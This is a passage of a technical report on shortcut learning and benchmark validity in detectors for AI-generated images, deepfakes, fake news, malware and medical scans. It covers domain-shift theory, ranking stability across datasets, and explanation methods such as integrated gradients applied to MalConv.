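Here *N* is the number of training examples, and both terms are measured in bits. With little data, the complexity term dominates, so a crude shortcut has the lowest total. As *N* increases, the error term grows until a more complex but more accurate rule has a lower total than the shortcut.

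The team tested this on handwritten digits in which the shape determined the label and the colour was a shortcut. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to shape. In another version, the images also contained many small watermarks that were harder to learn but predicted the label better than the shape did. Networks trained on these images first used the shape, then switched to the watermarks with still more data. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. In the worked example above, extra data from the same source would not help, because the shortcut is already the better predictor.

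Some evidence suggests that AI-image detectors learn shortcuts early in training. In *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) saw one detector's training error drop steeply within about 100 steps. They attribute this to shortcuts such as file type, subject matter and frequency patterns. A detector might also learn genuine traces of AI generation quickly, so the drop alone is weak evidence of shortcuts. Adding small random noise to the network's internal features slowed the drop and improved results on unseen generators. This fits their explanation but does not identify the shortcuts.

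### How datasets create shortcuts

The best-known example of a shortcut is a story that Geirhos and colleagues call the tank legend. An army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network does perfectly on held-out pictures but fails in the field. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. These events may never have happened, as versions of the story differ in the details and nobody has traced it to an original experiment.

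In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and used X-rays from Indiana University as an outside test. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH, so the source of an X-ray was a good guide to the diagnosis.

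The networks could easily identify the hospital system an image came from. One trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of the images. Geirhos and colleagues mention one possible cue, a metal token that appears on the scans and differs between hospitals. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have given an AUC of about 0.86 on the pooled data from both sources. The pneumonia detector trained on the pooled data reached an AUC of 0.93 on that data and 0.82 on the Indiana X-rays.

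To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates mattered, Zech and colleagues selected new training sets from the same two hospitals. When X-rays from both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the detector did about as well on the Indiana X-rays as on its own test data. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the detector scored higher on its own test data but not on the Indiana X-rays. This is stronger evidence than the drop in AUC alone, because only the pneumonia rates differed between the training sets.

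**File formats.** In the GenImage dataset, the photographs come from JPEG files, which discard fine detail to save space, while the generated images are PNG files, which discard nothing. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt et al., 2024) showed that detectors trained on GenImage learn from differences in compression and image size. Removing these differences from the training data raised the accuracy of two standard networks by more than 11 percentage points on images from generators they had not been trained on.

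Giving every file the same format may not remove the problem. *Fusion Under Component Failure*, published in September 2026, examined 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 faces made by StyleGAN, an older generator, all saved as JPEGs of the same size. The team checked the headers of the first 250 images in each class. Those photographs all had the same rounding table, and the generated faces all had a different, finer one, so a program could have separated these images using only their headers.

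The researchers made this check only after a reviewer prompted them. By then they had measured an AUC of 0.996 for their best detector on the collection. They do not know how much of that score came from compression, because they did not re-encode both classes the same way and test again. The same uncertainty affects their second test, on 80 screenshots, where none of the detectors was clearly better than guessing. The detectors may have failed on unfamiliar content or lost a compression cue they had relied on.

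A format difference in a dataset doesn't prove that a detector uses it. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) re-encoded 1,500 GenImage images so that photographs and generated images had the same final compression. The detectors they tested, including a version of AEROBLADE, need no training on labelled images, so they had no opportunity to learn the format as a shortcut. Overall AUC changed by no more than 0.01.

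The format difference still distorted one of their results. Before the correction, heavy compression appeared to improve one version of AEROBLADE, raising its AUC from 0.740 to 0.762. The photographs were already JPEG-compressed, so compressing everything again affected them less than the generated images. After the correction, the apparent improvement halved, and most of what remained came from a single generator. A benchmark can therefore give misleading results about a detector's robustness even if the detector has learned no shortcut from it.

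### Shortcuts and data leakage

Data leakage, where a detector gets information about the test cases that it would not have in real use, also inflates benchmark scores. For example, the NIH collection contains about 112,000 X-rays from about 31,000 patients. A random split by image would put X-rays from many of the same patients in both the training and test data, a problem that Gushchin and colleagues avoided by keeping related images together. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, found reports of leakage affecting about 300 papers in 17 fields.

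Testing on new cases from the same source can distinguish the two problems. If a detector recognised patients from its training data, its score will drop on new patients at the same hospital. If it uses a marker that the hospital puts on its scans, its score will stay high there and drop only at a hospital without that marker. Keeping all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set stops the detector from recognising test patients, but it can still use the hospital marker.

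Some cases are hard to classify, such as the original Epic Sepsis Model's reliance on doctors' decisions. Many researchers would call this leakage because part of the answer was in the input. But the records of those decisions were available to the model when it ran, so testing it on new patients at the same hospital would not have exposed the problem.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Learning theory gives an upper limit on how badly a detector can do on data from a new source. Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved that for every rule *h* in a given class of rules,

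ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ

**ε_T(h)** is the error rate on the new data (the target), which is what a user wants to know.

**ε_S(h)** is the error rate on the original data (the source). A benchmark estimates this.

**D** measures how different the two sources look to this class of rules. Take any two rules in the class, find how often they disagree on the source and on the target, and subtract one rate from the other. D is the largest such difference, ignoring the sign, over all pairs. (The paper writes it as half of a quantity called the HΔH-divergence.)

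**λ** is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single rule in the class can achieve. It is large if no rule works well on both domains.

The proof compares *h* with *h\**, the rule that achieves λ. On the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher on the target than on the source, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and D gives the bound.

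The bound rarely gives a useful number. Calculating λ requires labels from the new source, and anyone with enough of them can measure the detector's error directly. D is often close to its maximum of 1 for neural networks. In the X-ray case, one network could identify the hospital system almost perfectly. That network and one that gives the same answer for every image would disagree on nearly all X-rays from one hospital system and almost none from the other, which puts D near 1. The bound then allows any error rate up to 100%.

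Estimating D from a sample adds another term. This term depends on the VC dimension, which measures how many different labellings a class of rules can produce. For a VC dimension of one million and one million unlabelled images from each source, the paper's formula gives a term of more than 20, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Even when all the terms are known, the bound can be lower for the wrong detector. Suppose the class contains only the two rules from the worked example, one that follows the shortcut and one that follows the intended feature. They disagree on 11.6% of the benchmark images and on 50% of the new images, where the shortcut is uninformative, so D is 0.384. The rule that follows the intended feature has the lower combined error, 0.10 on each source, so λ is 0.20.

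| Rule | Benchmark error | Upper limit on new error | Actual new error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the shortcut | 0.02 | 0.604 | 0.50 |
| Follows the intended feature | 0.10 | 0.684 | 0.10 |

D and λ are the same for every rule in the class, so the bound ranks rules only by their benchmark error. Here, the rule it ranks higher does no better than guessing on the new data.

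## Does a higher benchmark score predict better results on new data?

A benchmark can overstate how well every detector will do on new data and still rank the detectors correctly. A buyer who relied on it would get less accuracy than expected but would still pick the better product. The basic experiments date from 2019 to 2024, and most used general image classifiers, which sort pictures into many categories. In these experiments, rankings often held on new data, with some serious exceptions. In 2025 and 2026, researchers have mainly studied when the exceptions occur.

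### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, had crowdworkers check them under the original instructions, and selected 10,000. They scored classifiers spanning a decade on both test sets.

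| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Most classifiers lost 11 to 14 points, but their order hardly changed. A straight line describes the results well:

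new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Because the slope is above 1, models that scored one point higher on the old test set scored, on average, slightly more than one point higher on the new one. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, where accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points and the slope was 1.69.

The slope also makes test-set reuse an unlikely cause of the losses. If researchers had gradually tuned their classifiers to the old test images, the later classifiers should have gained little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest candidate images, the classifiers recovered almost all of their original accuracy.

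### A line through thousands of models

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far this regularity extends, using many pairs of datasets and more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour rules to modern networks. When models trained on older satellite images were tested on images from later years, a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation in their accuracy on the later images. More training data, longer training and different settings moved models along the line but not off it. The fit was looser for wildlife photographs from new camera locations, where the line accounted for 88% of the variation among pretrained networks and 54% among networks trained from scratch.

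The lines are straightest after a probit transformation, which converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2). Miller and colleagues proved that such a line appears in a simple setting with two classes and linear classifiers:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(benchmark accuracy)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, and the shift multiplies the useful signal by α and the noise by γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy on the benchmark has 87.5% on the new data, and one with 99% has 94.8%, so both lose accuracy but their ranking stays the same.

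The shift in this setting also moves the inputs in one random direction. When the data have many dimensions, moving in a random direction barely changes the features that any given classifier relies on, so it has little effect on the ranking. The proof fails if the direction depends on the classifiers, because an adversary who knows the classifiers can choose a direction that hurts some far more than others.

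### Effective robustness

Where a line exists, it gives a fairer test of robustness than the fall in accuracy alone. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used it to define effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on new data − accuracy predicted by the line

Suppose a classifier scores 81.3% on the old ImageNet test set and 75% on the new one. The line above predicts 70% on the new set, so the classifier's effective robustness is 5 points. Suppose a second classifier also scores 75% on the new set, but scored 85% on the old one. The line predicts 74.2% for it, so its effective robustness is only 0.8 points.

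Pretraining on other data can lift a model above the line, but often doesn't. Miller and colleagues found that without further training, two versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, were slightly above the line on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 did better on both the original and rebuilt test sets, but stayed on the line.

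### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data, because their scores can't be used to choose between them.

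In one experiment, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. The team then stress-tested every copy on two datasets, ImageNet-C and ObjectNet. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet's validation images with added corruptions, which the team used at their highest strength. ObjectNet contains photographs of objects in varied settings and positions.

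| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The copies' accuracies were about 20 times as spread out on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones, since every confidence interval for the correlation included zero. The copies had also learned partly different rules. On average, two copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

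The spread is still small compared with the average loss. Even a copy three standard deviations above average would get only 27% of the pixelated images right, so no choice of seed would have solved the problem.

The experiment also doesn't contradict the ImageNet replication, because the classifiers in the replication differed by tens of points, while these copies differed by a few tenths. A benchmark that separates AlexNet from a modern network can still be useless for choosing among nearly equal models. People who compare leading detectors often face that choice, because the scores are all close to the maximum.

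D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the seed. The copies' AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two copies with nearly identical calibration on familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one.

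Detectors with the same benchmark accuracy can perform very differently on new data. Miller and colleagues used the Camelyon17 dataset to train networks to detect tumour tissue in slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from another hospital. Among detectors with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

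### When higher scores go with worse results

A higher benchmark score can also predict worse results on new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on new data. On such datasets, a developer who selects models by validation score will miss the most robust ones.

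Memorising wrong labels is one way this can happen. To fit a mislabelled image, a network must use details that have nothing to do with what the image shows. This may do little harm on similar images, but it causes errors when those details change in new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with more than 400 networks that identified objects in satellite images. They created a shortcut by linking the type of object to the geographic region in the training data, and they corrupted labels with a probability of 50%.

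Among networks that had memorised all the training labels, including the wrong ones, those with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on new data. With clean labels, networks with higher in-distribution accuracy did better on new data, even though the shortcut was still there. The relation was also positive, but weaker, when networks did not fit the noisy labels completely. So the shortcut alone was not enough to reverse the relation in this experiment.

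A noise rate of 50% is extreme, and in a smaller experiment with coloured digits, Sanyal and colleagues found a positive relation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on shifted data at low noise rates. More training data may not help when labels are noisy. In their simulations, larger training sets always raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data when the labels were noisy.

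### What averages can hide

A positive correlation across a whole dataset can hide a negative one in much of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth. Networks that were more accurate on familiar X-rays were generally more accurate on the new ones, with a correlation of 0.86. The team then searched the new X-rays for a large subset where the correlation was as low as possible, and found one of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, where it was −0.60. The positive correlation overall must have come from the other 23%.

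The search also found large subsets with correlations of about −0.3 or lower in other detection tasks:

| Task | New examples | Largest subset found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Tumour tissue, first hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Tumour tissue, second hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |

Such a search could find patterns that exist only by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images using one group of networks and measured the correlation with another. The correlation was still negative, though weaker when the two groups had different architectures. On random subsets, it stayed positive. On the images that networks misclassified most often, it was near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal.

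Because the method deliberately picks out bad cases, its results show that large problem groups exist within these datasets, but not that any particular hospital's patients would resemble them. Models that had learned from images and text, without the team training them on these tasks, had positive correlations even on the selected subsets. The researchers do not take this as proof of robustness, because the two sets of images may have been equally new, or equally familiar, to those models.

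### What decides whether the ranking holds

The results may conflict because different shifts have different effects on the features behind the high scores. Rebuilding ImageNet made the images harder to classify but left the useful features intact, so better classifiers kept their lead. If a shift breaks a shortcut, a model that led because of that shortcut loses its lead, as in the earlier example with two features.

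*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a shift in the data can reliably reveal that a model depends on a shortcut. Under those conditions, there should not be a strong positive correlation between models' accuracy on the old data and on the new data. Most popular robustness benchmarks do show this correlation, which suggests that they don't break the shortcuts they are supposed to test. If so, a detector's good result on one of them is weak evidence that it would still work when a shortcut fails.

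Methods for predicting accuracy on new data without labels have the same problem. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that they fail when the data contain subgroups with strong shortcuts. When the subgroups were individual categories of an image dataset, without such shortcuts, predictions from the five methods tested ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

Developers could check whether a model relies on a shortcut by testing it on the rare validation examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, but there may be too few of them. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the smallest groups had only two examples in every dataset but one, so a model could get both right by luck. Validation scores that gave each group equal weight overstated the test results and were sometimes higher for the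 wrong settings.

### Detectors of fakes, malware and attacks

Shortcuts probably fail more often for these detectors than for general image classifiers. A dog looks much the same in old and new photographs, but a new generator or attack may leave none of the traces that earlier ones did. There is strong evidence that these detectors lose accuracy on new data, but much weaker evidence that their ranking changes, because few studies compare many detectors on both benchmark and new data.

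**Deepfakes.** All the video detectors in *HumanForge* (2026) did clearly worse on videos from generators that were not in their training data. A detector in *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* (2026) recognised more than 92% of real videos from other datasets in all but one case, but its ability to catch fakes did not transfer. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) found that simple linear classifiers using features from general-purpose models came close to specialised detectors on video, image and audio benchmarks, so high scores may not require much forensic skill.

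Other evidence suggests that detectors with higher benchmark scores also do better on new data. In *Paired Geometric Supervision for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026), three versions of a new detector had higher AUCs than six existing methods, both on familiar data and on average across 17 unfamiliar benchmarks. But this is a small comparison by the new detector's developers. Their main result was a lead of 1.24 points over the best competing method, and one version's lead was not statistically significant.

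A detector whose score drops more on new data can still be the better detector. On Yu and colleagues' news images, Effort had the smallest drop but still scored lower than a detector with a much larger one. The same caution applies to an experiment with partly repainted images, described later in this report, in which detectors with higher scores had larger drops.

**Fake news.** *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) comes closer to a real reversal. It tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on a widely used collection of fake and genuine news in which signs of an article's source predict the label. With a random split, DistilBERT had an F1 score of 0.999. F1 combines precision and the true positive rate, and its maximum is 1. On topics absent from its training data, the model averaged 0.26, although its validation score was still 0.9999.

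Much of that fall came from the choice of threshold, since the best possible one would have given an F1 of 0.80. But a simpler linear model also ranked the articles on the new topics better than DistilBERT did. The linear model's average precision, which does not depend on a single threshold, was 0.95, while DistilBERT's runs averaged 0.86 and the best reached 0.92. DistilBERT had learned the signs of the source more thoroughly, so it lost more when they stopped being useful. This is one comparison on one dataset.

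*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) found that malware detectors did far worse on users' computers than in sandboxes, the isolated machines where researchers run suspicious programs. Related programs behave very similarly in a sandbox but vary more on users' computers. Detectors in real use also usually receive only the samples that are hardest to classify. These differences help explain the loss of accuracy, but we can't tell from them whether the best detector in the sandbox is still the best outside it.

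Developers can look for attacks on language models with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained several types of probe on 28 of 29 datasets and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points across the omitted datasets, compared with about 1 point in ordinary cross-validation. Accuracy depended more on which dataset was left out than on the type of probe, so a small lead in cross-validation would be a poor reason to choose one type over another. Some of the variation may come from the fixed threshold of 0.5, because only 7 of the 29 datasets contained both positive and negative examples. On the other 22, accuracy measures only one of the two error rates, and moving the threshold could change it greatly.

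## How can explanation methods show what a detector ignores?

Tests on new data can show that a detector fails, but they seldom show which part of the input it relied on. Explanation methods are meant to identify that part for one input at a time. Integrated gradients divides the detector's output among the parts of the input. Masking removes parts and records how the output changes. A search for sufficient input subsets finds a small part that produces the same verdict on its own. Any of these methods might let a developer discover, before a malware detector fails in use, that it depends on bytes unrelated to what a program does.

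### Integrated gradients

An attribution is a number for how much one part of the input, such as a pixel or a byte, contributed to the detector's output. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when that part changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that the gradient is inadequate as an attribution because it can be zero for a part that contributed. For example, if an output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, the gradient at x = 2 is zero. x would get no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. The same can happen in a detector whose output is already close to its maximum.

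Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input with a reference input, which stands for the absence of any signal. For image classifiers this is often a black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the reference input to the real one and adds up the gradients along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂x_i at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Here f is the detector's output, x is the real input, x′ is the reference input and i is the feature in question. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves along a line from the reference input to the real one. The integral is therefore the average gradient along that line, and the formula multiplies it by the change in the feature.

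Take f = x₁ · x₂ at the input (2, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference input:

1. The points on the line are (2α, 3α).
2. The gradient of f for x₁ is x₂, which equals 3α on the line. The gradient for x₂ is x₁, which equals 2α.
3. Between α = 0 and α = 1, the average of 3α is 1.5 and the average of 2α is 1.
4. The attribution of x₁ is 2 × 1.5 = 3, and the attribution of x₂ is 3 × 1 = 3.

The two attributions add up to 6, which is f's output at (2, 3) minus its output at the reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove it for nearly all the functions that neural networks compute. The equal split makes sense here because neither feature changes the output while the other is zero.

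In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. With 20 points, each attribution in the example comes to 3.15 and the total is 5% too high; with 300 points, the excess falls to 0.3%. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough, and advised developers to check that the attributions add up to the right total.

The result depends on the reference input. If it were (1, 1) in the example, x₁ would receive 2 and x₂ would receive 3. The total would be 5 because the output at the reference input is 1. The paper recommends a reference input that carries no signal and gives an output close to zero.

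The case for integrated gradients rests partly on axioms. One requires networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions, and another requires a feature that the function does not depend on to get zero attribution. Among methods that follow a single path from the reference input to the real one, only integrated gradients, which follows a straight line, also treats interchangeable features alike. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so integrated gradients still depends on assumptions.

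Averaging over several paths satisfies the same axioms as integrated gradients but can give different answers. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two input features, the input is (1, 3) and the reference input is (0, 0). Integrated gradients credits the first feature with the whole output of 1. One path-averaging method switches the features from their reference values to their real values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes in output. It credits each feature with one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

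### Masking parts of the input

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used masking, which needs no gradients. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the classifier's top answer was "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it became "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and not the ball.

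When a network processed a photograph of a car, its strongest internal response was to the lettering, but its output was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong internal response therefore doesn't reliably show which part of the input most affects the output.

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that 26 existing explanation methods were variants of masking that differed in three choices. The first is what to put in place of the missing part, such as grey, zeros, the average value or values from other examples. The second is what to measure, such as the output or the size of the error. The third is how to turn the measurements into a score for each part.

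Those choices can change the scores even in the small example above. Replacing either feature of x₁ · x₂ with zero lowers the output from 6 to 0, so masking one feature at a time gives each a score of 6, for a total of 12. Averaging over both orders of removal gives each a score of 3, as integrated gradients does.

When a detector uses several redundant clues, masking them one at a time can also make it seem to ignore all of them. Suppose a detector outputs the larger of two numbers, and both are 3. Replacing either number with zero leaves the output at 3, so both would appear irrelevant, although replacing both would lower the output to zero.

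### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed a method that deals with such backups. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of features that keeps the detector's output at or above its threshold when everything else is masked. Their procedure finds these subsets as follows:

1. Try masking each remaining feature and find the one whose removal lowers the output least. Keep that feature masked.
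2. Repeat until every feature is masked, and record the order.
3. Restore the features in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold again. The restored features form a sufficient subset.
4. Mask that subset and search the remaining features for another one. Stop when they can no longer reach the threshold together.

The second step keeps removing features after the output first falls below the threshold because removing more features can raise the output again. If the function returns the larger of two numbers, the input is (3, 3) and the threshold is 3, the procedure finds two subsets of one feature each. If the function is x₁ · x₂, the input is (2, 3) and the threshold is 6, it finds one subset containing both features.

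Masking all the subsets the search finds always changes the verdict, and each subset needs all of its features. But because the search removes one feature at a time, it can miss a smaller subset elsewhere in the input. It is also slow, needing roughly half a million evaluations to find the first subset in an image of 32 by 32 pixels.

The researchers masked features by replacing them with their average value over the dataset. Replacing them with zeros changed the predictions more, which suggests that zeros carry more information of their own.

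If a small part of the input is enough to produce the detector's output, the detector doesn't need the rest, but it may still respond to the rest when it is present. To show that a detector ignores part of the input, a developer has to change that part and see that the output stays the same, and also check that nothing else is compensating for the change.

### MalConv and the parts of a Windows program

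The best-studied example of a detector with misplaced attention is MalConv, a neural network that classifies Windows programs as malicious or benign from their raw bytes. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*. To interpret the studies of MalConv, it helps to know what a Windows program file contains:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| DOS header | A remnant kept for compatibility with MS-DOS, an operating system from the 1980s, and a pointer to the next header |
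| PE header | Information that Windows needs to load the program, including the COFF header, the "optional" header and a list of sections |
| Code section, usually named .text | The compiled instructions |
| Data sections, such as .data | Variables and other data that the program uses |
| Resource section, .rsrc | Icons and similar material, and sometimes code |
| Slack bytes | Unused padding between sections |
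| Overlay | Any bytes added after the last section |

(PE stands for Portable Executable, the name of the file format.)

A program's behavior depends mainly on its code, so a security expert would expect a malware detector to rely on the code section. However, Raff and colleagues report that a network trained only on the PE header reached a balanced accuracy of 91% on one test set and 84% on another. A detector that uses the header may therefore have found real evidence, or a shortcut that works only for programs from certain sources.

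The group already knew of one such shortcut from earlier work, in which detectors trained on benign programs from a clean installation of Windows learned to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign". The team trained MalConv on 400,000 files from an antivirus company. MalConv's balanced accuracy was 90% on other files from that company and 88% on a test set from public sources.

MalConv takes up to the first 2 MB of a file and converts each byte into eight learned numbers. Each of its 128 filters scans the file in blocks of 500 bytes. Only each filter's strongest response reaches the final layers, so at most 128 blocks can determine the verdict.

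### Three studies of what MalConv uses

Raff and colleagues used this design to find which part of the file held the block that gave each filter its strongest response, for 224 files. The PE header contained 61% of the blocks that pointed to "malicious" and 58% of those that pointed to "benign". The two kinds of code section accounted for only 13% and 15%. The team still presented the result as progress, because earlier detectors based on short byte sequences had taken almost all their information from the header.

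Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, applied integrated gradients to a public version of MalConv that takes only 1 MB of input. They considered two reference inputs, a file full of zeros and an empty file, which MalConv represents with a special padding value. They chose the empty file because MalConv gave the file of zeros a 20% chance of being malware.

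"Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries" found attributions on parts of the DOS header that are the same in every Windows program and so should not help to tell malicious programs from benign ones. It concluded that MalConv classifies programs mostly by their headers, "almost ignoring the data and text sections". The paper's own chart doesn't support the second half of that claim. The COFF and optional headers have the larger share of the attribution, but the code section also has a large share, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also showed that the reliance on headers made the detector easy to mislead. This is stronger evidence than the attributions alone, because it comes from a direct test of the detector's output.

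In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (2025), Perasso, Lozza and colleagues measured the shares on more files. They applied integrated gradients to 210 malicious and 210 benign programs, with an empty file as the reference input. Besides MalConv, they tested BBDNN, a deeper network that takes only the first 100 KB of a file. The last column below covers everything outside the parts they measured, including the PE header.

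| Detector and files | Code | Slack bytes | DOS header | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, benign | 54% | 26% | 5% | 16% |
| MalConv, malicious | 51% | 9% | 7% | 33% |
| BBDNN, benign | 48% | 41% | 2% | 9% |
| BBDNN, malicious | 55% | 11% | 3% | 31% |

The code section received about half of the total in every row, so on this measure neither detector ignores it. Surprisingly, slack bytes, which are empty padding, accounted for a quarter of the total when MalConv classified benign programs. All the benign programs came from a Windows 11 system folder, so this figure may reflect how Microsoft builds its software and could differ for programs from other companies.

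The overlay, which is the data at the end of the file, had a score of exactly zero for both detectors. Most of the files were longer than 1 MB, so their final bytes were past the part that either detector reads. The zero therefore does not show that the detectors would ignore an overlay if they read one.

### Why the three answers differ

The studies used different versions of MalConv and different files, and they also summarised the evidence in different ways:

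| Study | Measure | PE header | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raff and colleagues | Number of blocks with the strongest filter responses | 58–61% | 13–15% |
| Demetrio and colleagues | Sum of attributions, with positive and negative values cancelling | Largest share | Large, but smaller |
| Perasso and colleagues | Sum of squared attributions | At most 16% (benign) or 33% (malicious) | 54% (benign) or 51% (malicious) |

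(The upper limits in the last row assume that the measured parts of the file don't overlap.)

The choice of measure alone could produce such a disagreement. For example, a file might have ten header bytes, each with an attribution of +4, and 100 code bytes, 55 with +2 and 45 with −2.

| Measure | Header | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, with positive and negative values cancelling | 67% | 33% |
| Sum of sizes, ignoring the sign | 17% | 83% |
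| Sum of squares | 29% | 71% |
| Share of the ten largest attributions | 100% | 0% |

Every row uses the same attributions. In the first, the code loses most of its weight because evidence for and against malware cancels out. The second and third count that evidence in full, and squaring gives extra weight to the large values in the header. The last row includes only the strongest values, which resembles Raff and colleagues' count.

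A code section usually has far more bytes than a header, so it can receive a larger total attribution even if each of its bytes matters less. Perasso and colleagues acknowledge that larger sections contribute more to their totals. In the imagined file, attributions have an average magnitude of 4 for header bytes and 2 for code bytes, so a per-byte comparison would again rank the header first.

Because of these differences, no single percentage can describe how much MalConv uses a file's code section. There is good evidence that parts of the file with little or no effect on what the program does considerably influence the verdict, but the claim that MalConv almost ignores the code is too strong.

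### A source tag and marks on X-rays

Explanation methods had already exposed shortcuts in image classifiers, where anyone can judge whether the highlighted part makes sense. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of photographs. The paper used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels. For some photographs of horses, the attributions were concentrated on a line of text in the corner naming the picture's source.

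About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection had this tag. The classifier no longer detected a horse in one of these photographs after the researchers removed the tag, and it detected a horse in a picture of a car after they added it. Held-out photographs from the same collection had the same tags.

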